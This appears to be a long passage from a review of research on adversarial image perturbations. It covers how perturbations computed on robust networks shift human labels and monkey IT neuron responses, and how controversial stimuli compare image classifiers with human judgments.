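The high score for noise is less impressive than it looks, because noise contains no original animal to compete with the target. The task therefore resembles the experiments with fooling images, in which a hint of the right colour or shape can be enough to choose among a few labels. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that, for some targets, pictures made from noise often looked unconvincing.

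The researchers also tried nine animals that were not among the original answers, including koalas, octopuses and zebras. They averaged the network's internal responses to 60 photographs of each animal, then perturbed a picture to move the network's response to it towards that average. This also worked, but less well on average. They could also target a mixture of two animals, such as a frog and a bird, aiming to split people's answers equally between them. The results were imperfect, but the networks often combined features of both animals instead of placing them side by side. Mixtures of three were much harder to achieve with perturbations of size 30.

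Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between categories "wormholes". The image of a dog and the image that people call a crab are close together in pixel space, although dogs and crabs have little in common. The 60% average suggests that such routes are common, but the researchers leave open whether every photograph has one to every category and whether the same routes work for everyone. They required answers from only two people per picture, so the data are better evidence of averages over many pictures than of how consistently any one picture affects different viewers.

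### Why attacks on robust networks draw recognisable features

Adversarial training changes which patterns a network can rely on. Suppose the strength of some pattern, measured in L2 units, averages +m in photographs of cats and −m in photographs of dogs. A perturbation of size ε can shift this strength by at most ε. If m is smaller than ε, an attacker can make the value for a typical cat negative, like a dog's, so a network trained under such attacks learns not to rely on the pattern. If m is much larger than ε, the pattern still separates the two animals after the attack and remains useful.

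A standard network uses both strong patterns and weak ones, called non-robust features. An attack can exploit the weak ones, which are very numerous. The resulting perturbation can look like noise even at size 30, because the search doesn't favour patterns that a person would recognise. In a level-3 network, few patterns with m below 3 still influence the answer, so changing the label requires altering stronger patterns, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of a shell. People use many of these patterns too.

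This account also suggests why level 3 beat the other levels. A level-1 network may still rely on too many weak patterns, while level-10 training may discard some medium-strength patterns that help people tell animals apart. Gaziv and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric version. For each category, they consider the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% probability, and estimate how many dimensions that set occupies. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until the network is confident, and repeat this many times. If λⱼ is the variance of the resulting images along direction j, one measure of dimension is

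d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in others, d is 20. For CIFAR-10 photographs of one category, d is about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently assigns to one category, d is about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. Such a set fills nearly the whole space, so every photograph is close to an image that the network labels "cat" but that need not look like a cat.

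Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets that were farther from a random starting image. Even the most robust network's sets had a dimension of about 250, and most of the generated images looked like noise. The exceptions came from the most robust networks and the categories with the lowest dimensions. For a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the researchers could recognise the horse (dimension 140), dog (133) and deer (80). They could recognise no animals from a network with 43% accuracy under attack. The researchers judged the images themselves, and a correlation across networks does not prove that reducing the dimension would make perturbations meaningful to people. But the pattern fits the standard network's failure in the nine-animal task and the unconvincing pictures that even the level-3 network sometimes made from noise.

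In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) computed perturbations on networks fitted to recordings of human brain activity. A small perturbation computed on one standard network had little effect on the others, even when all of them predicted brain responses about equally well. Perturbations from robust networks transferred better. When each perturbation was allowed to grow until it had a fixed effect on its own network, those from robust networks also changed the picture in understandable ways, such as making it more or less face-like for a brain region that responds to faces. These perturbations were much larger, which partly explains why they were easier to see. The results are computed predictions, and the images were not tested on people or brains.

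In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, by contrast, perturbations designed with standard and robust networks had the same size limit, and people responded only to those designed with robust networks. Robust networks are therefore better guides to changes that people notice. But as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a perturbation can change the responses of both a network and people even if the two only partly match, so this result does not mean that robust networks divide images into categories as people do.

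### Fooled, or shown a different animal?

If a perturbed image of a dog looks like a crab, "crab" may be the correct label. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues considered this objection to their experiment. They replied that viewers without a time limit generally still gave the original label, so the hurried participants had made a mistake. They added that anyone who fooled people with unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labels.

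The pictures from robust networks come close to that situation. At size 20, they disrupted people's answers about as much after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. Viewing for 800 milliseconds is usually plenty of time to recognise an animal, though it is not unlimited.

A perturbation of size 30 is not faint, since it changes each pixel value by about 20 levels on average. If the search concentrates the change in a quarter of the picture, the average there is about 40 levels. A perturbation of the same size could also form a line drawing. It could shift all three colour values by 77 levels in about 3,300 pixels, enough for a line two pixels wide and more than seven times as long as the picture is wide. A person with a drawing program could probably sketch a recognisable cat within that limit. The study did not test such a drawing for comparison, and simple blending is a weak substitute.

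For many of the pictures at size 30, then, the perturbation seems to have changed the animal rather than fooled the viewer. The finding about distance is still surprising, because a change that is small compared with the gap between two ordinary photographs can replace one animal with another. But a person who reports the new animal is not showing the weakness that made adversarial perturbations famous, in which the label changes and the picture seems not to.

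Which description is right depends on the patterns a perturbation alters, not just on its size. The 2018 perturbations, with an L∞ limit of 32 levels, could have an L2 size of up to about 49, yet people with unlimited viewing time usually still gave the images their original label. An attack on a robust network is more likely to alter the patterns people use to recognize the animal.

That is a problem for benchmarks, which assume that a perturbation within the limit never changes the correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ limit of 8 levels. Their best network classified 73.7% of the attacked images correctly, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, then labelled the 2,629 attacked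 images that the network got wrong.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these pictures correctly, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. The team judged a picture still valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer fitted their label. In about 280 of those (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The team saw clear depictions of the wrong object in these pictures and nothing clear in the rest.

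The study was small, and its human raters knew the project. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The result still makes it hard to defend the rule that changes of 8 levels always preserve the label. If the rule fails for 727 of the 10,000 test pictures, a network that agreed perfectly with people would lose about 7 percentage points on the benchmark.

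Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, close to the ceiling they predicted for networks with unlimited computing power. This estimate assumes that people would correctly label every picture the network got right, which nobody checked, so it is an upper estimate and its match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports something similar for a defence that combines predictions from many layers of one network and from several resolutions. The note mainly corrects another team's attack, which had accidentally changed pixel values by up to 160 levels instead of 8. When Fort kept his own attacks within 8 levels, the successful ones "not infrequently" changed what people saw. His published evidence is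 two pictures, a house that became a road and a sea that became a mountain. He showed them to a lecture audience with a short list of possible answers, and most people chose the network's new label. He did not include unaltered versions or control noise, or choose the pictures at random, so the demonstration illustrates the effect but can't establish how common it is.

### Why standard networks affected one task and not the other

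In August 2023, the same month that Gaziv and colleagues released their paper, Veerabadran and colleagues reported that perturbations from standard networks do influence people. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Paired pictures | Naming one of nine animals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks attacked | Six together | One |
| Perturbation size | L∞ limits of 2 to 16 levels | L2 sizes up to 30, about 20 levels on average |
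| Viewing time | Unlimited | 200 milliseconds |
| Role of the original object | Gives no help in choosing | Is one of the possible answers |
| Effect on people | 52% chose the predicted picture at 2 levels (chance 50%) | Almost none |

The perturbations that had almost no effect were the larger ones, so size cannot explain the difference. The shorter viewing time does not seem to be the reason either, since brief exposure should make people easier to influence.

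The task matters much more. Even in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations of 16 levels biased choices between paired pictures but caused few errors when people classified single pictures. To misclassify a single picture as the target, people have to choose the target over an animal they can plainly see.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of task matters. Suppose a picture produces a noisy impression of each of the nine animals and the person names the strongest. To name 88.4% of unaltered photographs correctly, a person's impression of the true animal must average about 2.8 standard deviations above the rest. In the paired task, a bias of 8 percentage points, typical of the larger perturbations, corresponds to a shift of about 0.29 standard deviations. Adding all of that shift to the target's impression in the naming task raises the share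 of target answers from about 1.5% to 2.5%, and total errors by about one percentage point. In the random-noise test by Gaziv and colleagues, the standard error on such error rates was nearly 3 percentage points. An effect that was clear in the paired task could therefore have gone unnoticed in the naming task.

The gap was probably wider because the paired-picture perturbations were designed against more than one network and had to remain effective after rotation and rescaling, while Gaziv and colleagues attacked a single standard network without that requirement. Even a second standard ResNet50 responded less to their perturbations than the attacked network did, so some of the change was specific to that network and was unlikely to affect a person.

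The results are therefore compatible, since Gaziv and colleagues describe people as very weakly sensitive, rather than immune, to standard-network perturbations. But neither paper separates the effect of the task from that of the number of networks. Separating them would require an experiment that uses the same perturbations in both tasks, some designed with one standard network, some with several together and some with a robust network, all at the same size. Including robust-network perturbations at 2 levels would be especially useful, because a change that small is very unlikely to make a dog look like a crab. If these perturbations biased paired choices by much more than 2 points, robust networks would be better guides to human perception even where the picture has clearly kept its original label.

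## Recordings from monkey visual cortex

A naming task can miss a small effect, because a person may give the same answer even if the perturbation has altered activity in their visual areas. Recordings from neurons can reveal such a change, because firing rates can change slightly.

Most of this work uses macaque monkeys, since surgeons have to implant the electrodes in the brain. Researchers usually record from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. IT is loosely comparable to the layer just before a network's final scores, because later brain areas use its activity to identify the object. Each electrode usually picks up several neighbouring neurons, so researchers refer to a neural "site" rather than a neuron.

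### A daily attack on 21 sites

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured how far small perturbations can change a site's response. For site i, photograph x and an L2 limit of ε, they define sensitivity as the largest change in the response r that any perturbation within the limit can cause:

sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ) |

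They average this over many photographs and divide by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered photographs. A result of 1 means that the perturbation changes the response by as much as responses to unaltered photographs typically differ from their mean. Dividing by σᵢ lets them compare a site's response, measured in spikes per second, with the output of a network unit, which has no physical scale.

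Finding the largest change requires a gradient, which a brain doesn't provide. The team therefore built a model of the sites and improved it every day:

1. They took a robust ResNet50, trained against perturbations up to an L2 size of 2, and added a layer with one output for each of the 21 sites.
2. They used projected gradient descent on this model to perturb new photographs, aiming at one site at a time. They tried both to raise and to lower its response, and kept the version with the larger predicted effect.
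3. They showed a monkey the clean and perturbed photographs in random order for 100 milliseconds each, and counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
4. They retrained the model on the day's recordings and began again with new photographs.

The experiment ran for six days, with sessions of about five hours. Between the second day and the last, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the sites grew 2.7-fold. Random noise of the same size and blending in another photograph both had much less effect, which helps to explain why neuroscientists had not noticed this sensitivity before.

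A neuron's response also varies from one showing of a picture to the next, so its responses to the original and perturbed pictures will differ even if the perturbation does nothing. To avoid counting this variation as sensitivity, Guo and colleagues treated a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then cancels out on average. Wrong predictions about the direction make the estimate of sensitivity too low.

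### Sites compared with network units

The perturbations had L2 sizes from 1 to 10 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about two thirds of a level to 7 levels out of 255. In a standard ResNet50, they changed the responses of units in the second-to-last layer by more than ten times those units' normal spread, on average. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive. But units in two robust networks, trained against perturbations up to size 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

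The figures for the sites are lower bounds. The researchers used the exact gradient for each network unit and kept the best of 100 searches, but they had only an approximate model of each site. That model was also based on a robust network, so it may have missed patterns that affect neurons but not such networks. Better attacks could only raise the figures for the sites, so Guo and colleagues conclude that units in robust networks are already at least as robust as IT neurons. The evidence comes from 21 sites and two networks. The conclusion applies to single units, so it does not mean that a robust network recognises objects as reliably as a monkey does.

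The researchers also tested how stable a site's preferences are. They identified which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories drew the strongest and weakest responses from each site, then perturbed photographs from the weakest category to raise the response. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of size 2.5 made it respond to photographs of dogs as strongly as to photographs from its preferred category. The average size needed is slightly more than 2.5 according to the paper's text, but 4.0 across 17 sites according to a figure caption. Even 4.0 amounts to less than 3 levels per pixel value.

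At size 10, the perturbed photographs raised firing to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. Most of these perturbed photographs still did not look like anything in the preferred category. A site that responds most strongly to faces among ordinary photographs is therefore not strictly a face detector, since a picture of something else can make it fire faster.

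People barely notice the smallest of these changes. The team showed 50 online participants two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. When the pictures differed by a perturbation of size 1, participants answered correctly 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. All 21 sites in the monkey were sensitive to perturbations in the 1 to 10 range.

### Shifting some sites but not others

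In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the activity of chosen sites without changing activity at the others in the same recording. Two members of the team had worked on the nine-animal experiments with people, but this study did not measure behaviour.

The researchers ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys. On the first day they recorded the responses of up to about ten sites to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet50 to the recordings and used it to perturb new photographs. On the second day they showed the monkey the clean and perturbed versions, usually about 40 times each.

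Let Δ be the list of changes in the n sites' responses, and u a direction of length 1 that specifies which sites should change and in what proportion. The intended and unintended effects are

intended = Δ · u

unintended = ‖ Δ − (Δ · u)u ‖ / √(n − 1)

The second measure is the typical change in each direction other than the target. Both measures are in units of σ, the standard deviation of normal responses, after a correction for correlations between some sites. A site's normal responses span about 4σ from weakest to strongest. The search increased the intended effect and penalised the unintended one if it exceeded a small allowance.

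In one experiment, the researchers targeted three of seven sites one at a time. The targeted sites' responses rose by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average, while the other sites changed little. In four further experiments, they targeted combinations of sites, and the typical shift was 2.7σ. That was about 2.6 times the unintended effect on single pictures, or 4.9 times after averaging the changes over all the pictures.

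The side effect in any one direction was small compared with the intended shift, but all of them combined were slightly larger. A ratio of 2.6 implies an unintended change of about 1σ in each of the nine other directions, or about 3σ combined. The side effects pointed in different directions for different pictures, so a later brain area that combined activity over a second or two would receive a cleaner signal than a single picture provides.

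The sixth experiment imitated natural viewing. The researchers cut smartphone photographs into sequences of eight pictures, as if the eyes were moving around a scene, and perturbed every picture. The average changes in six sites spelled a recognisable "MIT" when plotted as a grid.

The model consistently predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed. It predicted effects of about 4σ to 10σ, depending on the target direction, and mostly correctly predicted which directions would be easier to shift. In a simulation, the team replaced the monkey with units from the same network and fitted the model to them in the usual way. The ratio of intended to unintended change was still five times lower than predicted. An imperfect fit between network units and recording sites could therefore account for much of the overprediction, even if the network were a perfect copy of the visual system.

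The model also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph. Each perturbation has to suit the image being viewed, so anyone using this method would need to know what the animal was about to see.

### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Many networks predict IT responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, so it is hard to tell which most resemble the brain. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) used perturbed pictures as a stricter test. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet50 to recordings from face-selective parts of IT, and the two predicted responses to new photographs with similar accuracy. They then chose the five most reliable recording sites. For each site and network, they altered ten photographs in 11 steps, from versions that should lower the site's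 response to versions that should raise it.

The next day, responses to the robust network's pictures followed the planned steps closely, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.47 for the standard network's pictures. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The team also made pictures that one network predicted would raise firing and the other predicted would lower it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. An abstract on the same work, *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), notes that the robust network mostly strengthened contours, such as the curves of a face, while the standard one mostly changed textures, such as fur.

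Five sites per monkey is a small sample, but a larger study by the same group supports the same conclusion. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques in IT and two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4, using ten networks that included vision transformers and convolutional designs. Adversarially trained versions of both consistently controlled neurons as intended, so the advantage does not depend on convolution. The group published a preprint, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, in August 2026.

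*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a network can predict neurons' responses well but control them badly. Researchers usually model a neuron's response as a weighted sum w · x of a network's features x. Accurate prediction only requires the sum to be right for natural photographs, but control requires changing the picture so that its features move in the direction of w.

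For example, suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which has a variance of 1 in natural photographs. The fitted model correctly gives A a weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 3 to an unrelated feature B, which has a variance of only 0.01 in natural photographs. The false weight adds just 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the model's predictions, so its predictions still correlate at 0.96 with the neuron's responses. But if a researcher changes the picture by one step along w, A rises by 1 and B by 3. The model then predicts an increase of 1² + 3² = 10, but the neuron's response rises by only 1.

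In real photographs, fine detail corresponds to B because it varies less than coarse structure. This matches the group's finding that networks that fail to control neurons tend to add fine detail that the neurons respond to weakly. Some of these networks could still predict which of *another* network's pictures would work. This also fits the example, because the false weight on B doesn't affect the prediction for a picture that changes A but not B.

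### The same question in models of human brain scans

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, released in September 2025, applies a similar test to models of the human brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing scans of four people who had all viewed the same 1,000 pictures. They fitted 14 pretrained networks, and several robust ones, to activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, then ran nearly two million attacks on the fitted models.

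An L2 change of 5, or about 3 levels, could move the standard networks' predicted response to a face to the far end of the region's range, while scrambled noise of the same size had little or no effect.

The researchers also compared which image changes each model was most sensitive to. For a small perturbation δ, the predicted change in the responses of 50 small volumes of the brain is approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix with one row for each volume and one column for each pixel value. The directions in which δ has the greatest effect are the leading singular vectors of J. These directions had a cosine similarity near zero between standard networks, while robust networks had more of them in common.

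McNeal and Ratan Murty treat the fragility of standard networks as a difference from the brain, reasoning that a change people cannot see should not alter a good model's predictions. The monkey recordings make that assumption doubtful for single recording sites, whose responses can change considerably when people would see little or no difference. The assumption may be safer for brain scans, because each measured volume averages over a very large number of neurons, but nobody has tested these perturbations in a scanner. The monkey experiments provide better evidence against standard networks, because the neurons did not respond as the networks predicted.

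### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox because primate perception seems stable, yet the neurons it depends on respond strongly to tiny changes in an image. They suggest that recognition may be less stable than researchers assume, or that an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across IT as a whole or in a later area.

The first explanation is partly right, since people do misname animals in images perturbed with robust networks. But targeted perturbations began to work on people only at an L2 size of about 9, while 2.5 to 4 was enough to reverse a site's preference. The monkey had no equivalent naming task, so these sizes are only roughly comparable, but the difference is still considerable.

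In *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard ResNet-101 to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then altered photographs of human faces until the predicted responses resembled those to monkey faces. The largest changes averaged 10 levels per pixel value, compared with about 84 between two unaltered faces. A classifier using the recorded neural responses labelled 32% to 38% of these pictures as monkey faces in three monkeys. Two other monkeys, which had learned to sort faces by touching a screen, chose "monkey" for 56% and 46% of the pictures, but mislabelled only 5% to 6% of clean human faces. Forty people who viewed each picture for a full second chose "monkey" for 24%, compared with 3% for clean faces and 2% to 6% for control pictures, which included random noise, blends and perturbations computed without the neural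 data. When the researchers rewarded one monkey for choosing the original label, its error rate on new pictures of this kind fell from 48% to 10% in a month. The changes were large enough to see, so the study provides little evidence about the faintest perturbations. The monkeys' choices changed even more often than the classifier's, so there was no sign that later brain areas corrected the errors for perturbations of this size.

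Evidence from human brains is weaker. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people while they viewed 48 pictures in clean, perturbed and randomly noisy versions. The patterns of brain activity differed slightly but significantly between types of noise, while people's category judgments did not get worse. However, the task could easily have missed a change in what people saw. Participants only had to say whether two successive pictures belonged to the same broad class, living or non-living, and all the perturbations targeted the label "gibbon". Half the pictures showed human or animal faces, so someone who saw a gibbon in one of them would still have put it in the correct class.

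| Study | Neural activity measured in | Choices measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | A monkey, 21 IT sites | People, who judged whether two pictures were identical |
| Gaziv and colleagues (2025) | Three monkeys, up to about ten IT sites at a time | None |
| Prince and colleagues | Two monkeys, five IT sites each | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three monkeys, face-selective neurons | Two other monkeys and 40 people |
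| Han and colleagues | 14 people, brain scans | The same 14 people |
| McNeal and Ratan Murty | Models only, fitted to earlier scans of four people | None, apart from a pilot test of visibility |

None of the monkey studies recorded from neurons while the same animal identified the perturbed pictures, so the second explanation rests mostly on reasoning. Averaging over many neurons is the simplest form of correction. Suppose a later area adds up the responses of N neurons, and each neuron's response differs by D between two categories. The sums for the two categories then differ by ND. If a perturbation of a given size can change any single neuron by at most s, its largest effect on the sum depends on how similar the neurons' weaknesses are:

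All neurons sensitive to the same change: Ns

Each neuron sensitive to an unrelated change: s√N

With 1,000 neurons, D = 0.5σ and s = 1σ, the categories are 500σ apart. A perturbation that affects all the neurons together can shift the sum by 1,000σ, easily enough to change the answer. If the neurons' weaknesses are unrelated, it can shift the sum by only about 32σ. This second formula assumes that the changes are small and that each neuron responds in proportion to them. A perturbation aimed at a single neuron, like those of Guo and colleagues, would shift the sum even less, because most of the other 999 would barely respond.

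The 2025 experiments give some support to the idea that the weaknesses are at least partly separate, because the researchers could raise the response at one site while its neighbours changed little. However, they recorded only about ten sites at once, and IT has roughly 10 million neurons. Gaziv and colleagues also suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same percept, because the perturbations looked nearly invisible to them. Nobody tested whether the monkeys or other people noticed the changes, and the search did not limit their size.

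Averaging is unlikely to be the full explanation, because networks do it too. A ResNet50 computes each of its scores as a weighted sum of 2,048 units. In the robust version trained at size 3, those units were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. Yet in the nine-animal experiments, a network of the same kind made as many errors as people when the perturbations it saw were about half as large as theirs.

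## Images on which robust networks and people disagree

A perturbation computed on a robust network can make people call a dog a crab even if the network only partly matches human perception.

Suppose a network scores a picture x for "crab" with a weighted sum w · x, and a person does so with a different one, v · x. Both lists of weights have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. A perturbation of L2 size L along w, the most effective direction for the network, changes the two scores by:

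Network: +L

Person: +L cos θ

At an angle of 60°, the person's score rises half as fast, so a perturbation twice as large has the same effect on the person. A researcher who only pushes pictures along w will find that people follow the network, a little behind. But a push of the same size along w − v has opposite effects:

Network: +L sin(θ/2)

Person: −L sin(θ/2)

At 60° the network's score rises by L/2 and the person's falls by L/2. Real networks and brains are more complicated, but the example shows how an attack on a network can shift people's judgments in the same direction and still fail to find the images on which the two disagree.

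Nobody can write down v for a person, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compare networks with each other instead. A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two networks confidently give it different labels. At least one network must be wrong, and people decide which after the search has finished. Because the search doesn't need a correct label, it doesn't need to limit the size of the perturbation to keep that label correct. This avoids the problem with large perturbations, which is that the animal in the picture may really have changed.

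Ordinary pictures are poor for comparing good classifiers because the classifiers agree on most of them. The same problem affects models of how similar two faces look. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), six models made overlapping predictions about randomly chosen faces, but each model's predictions were clearly distinct from all the others' on sets of faces optimised to make the models disagree.

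### Digits and small photographs

For networks A and B and two labels a and b, Golan and colleagues gave each image x the score

c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }

If a is "7" and b is "3", the score is high only when A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. All four terms matter because the researchers replaced softmax with a separate output for each digit, so a network can detect several digits or none. They started from random noise, changed the image step by step to raise the score, and accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

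The first experiment compared nine digit classifiers. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The researchers correlated these ratings with each network's outputs.

Images that two standard networks classified differently usually looked meaningless to people, so both networks were wrong. Training one of the networks on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs as examples of "no digit" did not fix this. When one of the two was a robust network trained on L2 perturbations, the images showed traces of digits, and people tended to agree with that network.

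A generative classifier predicted people's ratings best. It learns a model of how each digit looks and checks which model can best reproduce the image, whereas a standard classifier learns only what separates one digit from another. When the researchers tested images on which a generative and a standard classifier disagreed, people almost always recognised the digit that the generative one had chosen.

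The second experiment used seven classifiers for CIFAR-10, 60 people and two batches of 420 controversial images. A hybrid network, trained partly to classify images and partly to model them, predicted people's ratings best. Two robust networks came next, ahead of the standard ones. In both experiments, the average ratings of other people predicted a person's ratings better than any network did.

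Kriegeskorte concludes in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that generative computations play an important role in human vision. The results for digits support this better than the results for photographs. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid network did not differ significantly from the robust ones. Its advantage over them came from ordinary photographs, on which a standard network first trained on ImageNet did even better.

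The instructions may also have affected the CIFAR-10 ratings. Some people in pilot tests had rated every artificial image as containing nothing, so the researchers told participants that each image held hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for spotting difficult ones. This encourages educated guessing, which also complicated the experiments with fooling images.

When the researchers generated images to make robust networks disagree with each other, people often could not recognise the images. A network that confidently classifies such an image as a cat is wrong, but it was not trained to handle images without a recognisable object. A better test would use images in which people do see an object but robust networks disagree about what it is.

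### Searching an image generator

Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, published such a test in November 2026. Instead of changing pixels directly, they searched the output of BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns random numbers and a category into a picture. The search worked as follows:

1. They chose two robust networks and gave each a target label, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
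2. They described a picture by 130 numbers. Of these, 128 were BigGAN's random input and two set the mixture of the target categories.
3. They generated 22 candidate pictures, scored them with both networks and moved the search towards the better ones. They repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

If f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two networks, and A and B their targets, the search minimised

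ℒ = −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

This approaches zero only when both networks are nearly certain of their own targets. The search method, CMA-ES, uses no gradients. Gradients that mislead an attacker therefore don't protect a network from it, and the same procedure would work on a commercial system that reveals only its output probabilities.

Two of the four networks were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their developers had trained all four on ImageNet against perturbations with an L∞ limit of 4 levels out of 255. Under strong attacks of that size, the networks still labelled 42% to 62% of photographs correctly. The targets came from four animal and four vehicle categories.

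With six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories, eight searches for each combination made 2,688 in all. A picture qualified if each network gave its own target a higher probability than the other network's target. The researchers ranked the qualifying pictures by

C(x) = min{ f₁(A | x), f₂(B | x) }

and kept the top three for each combination. The score depends on the less certain network, so a picture with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40 scores only 0.40. The planned searches supplied 991 of the 1,008 pictures, and extra ones supplied the rest.

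Sixty people recruited online each judged 168 pictures without a time limit. They chose between the two target labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each picture.

### Why the networks averaged 50%

The first analysis tested each network on the 504 pictures made to set it against another:

| Network | Type | Match with people's answers | Confidence-weighted match (−1 to 1) |
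|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 48.6% | 0.021 |

The two networks behind a picture always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice. The match rates for each pair must therefore average exactly 50%, and so must those for all four networks together, as the figures in the table do. A result of about 50% does not by itself show that the networks lack information about human categories, even though it is well below the rate for people. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

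That average would be the same even for two networks that each disagree with people on only one picture in a thousand. The search skips nearly all the pictures that both networks get right and returns those that exactly one gets wrong. If the two networks are wrong equally often, each matches people on half of the returned pictures.

The experiment could have detected a network that matched people's choices better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one network's preferences, with as much variability as real people show. That network matched the simulated answers 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on its own pictures, which would leave an average of about 38% for the other three. With real people, the most uneven of the six comparisons between two networks split 57.9% to 42.1%, and none differed significantly from an even split after correction for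 multiple tests.

On the pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, the four networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. On answers that people marked "certain", they scored between 48.0% and 52.6%. The same arithmetic keeps these figures near 50%, so they are weak evidence of how far the networks are from people in general. They do rule out that one network does much better than the others when the picture is clear. The pictures were clear to people, since the majority answer among other viewers matched the "certain" answers about 93% of the time.

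The search results are stronger evidence than the 50% figure. For every pair of networks and every combination of categories, the search found pictures on which the two networks gave opposite answers, and people mostly agreed about what those pictures showed. Each network was therefore wrong, by most viewers' judgment, on roughly half of its 504 pictures. This shows that such errors exist and that a modest search can find them, but not how common they are among all the pictures BigGAN could produce.

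The constraint applies only partly to the confidence-weighted measure. For each participant, the measure ranks the trials by the person's confidence and, separately, by how strongly the network favors one label over the other. It multiplies the two ranks for each trial, makes the product negative if the answers differ, adds the products, and divides the sum by its largest possible value. Two opposed networks can both score above zero if each has stronger preferences on the trials where people agree with it.

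All four scores were positive, but only those of the two convolutional networks were significantly above zero. The networks' scores did not differ significantly from each other, so the results are weak evidence that convolutional networks are closer to people. Even ConvNeXt-L's score of 0.148 is small compared with the score of about 0.74 for other people's responses on the full set of pictures.

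### Networks that did not help to make the pictures

A network that had no part in making a picture can side with either label, so nothing fixes its average. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on pictures made with the other three, the match with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They then tested 17 more robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. These matched people's answers 60.7% to 73.2% of the time:

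| Comparison on the same pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One outside network and one person | 67.3% |
| Two outside networks | 67.2% |
| Two people | 81.3% |

Chance here is 50%, the score expected from a network whose choices are unrelated to people's. Corrected for guessing, agreement is 35% between a network and a person and 63% between two people. Before correction, the gap is 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0).

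The figures also give a rough idea of how often the networks chose the label that most people preferred. Individual participants gave the majority answer 88.1% of the time. If a network chooses the majority label on a share m of the pictures, and does equally well on clear and ambiguous ones, its expected match with individual people is

0.881m + 0.119(1 − m)

For this to equal 67.3%, m must be about 73%. The best outside network, at 73.2%, would have chosen the majority label on about 80% of the pictures.

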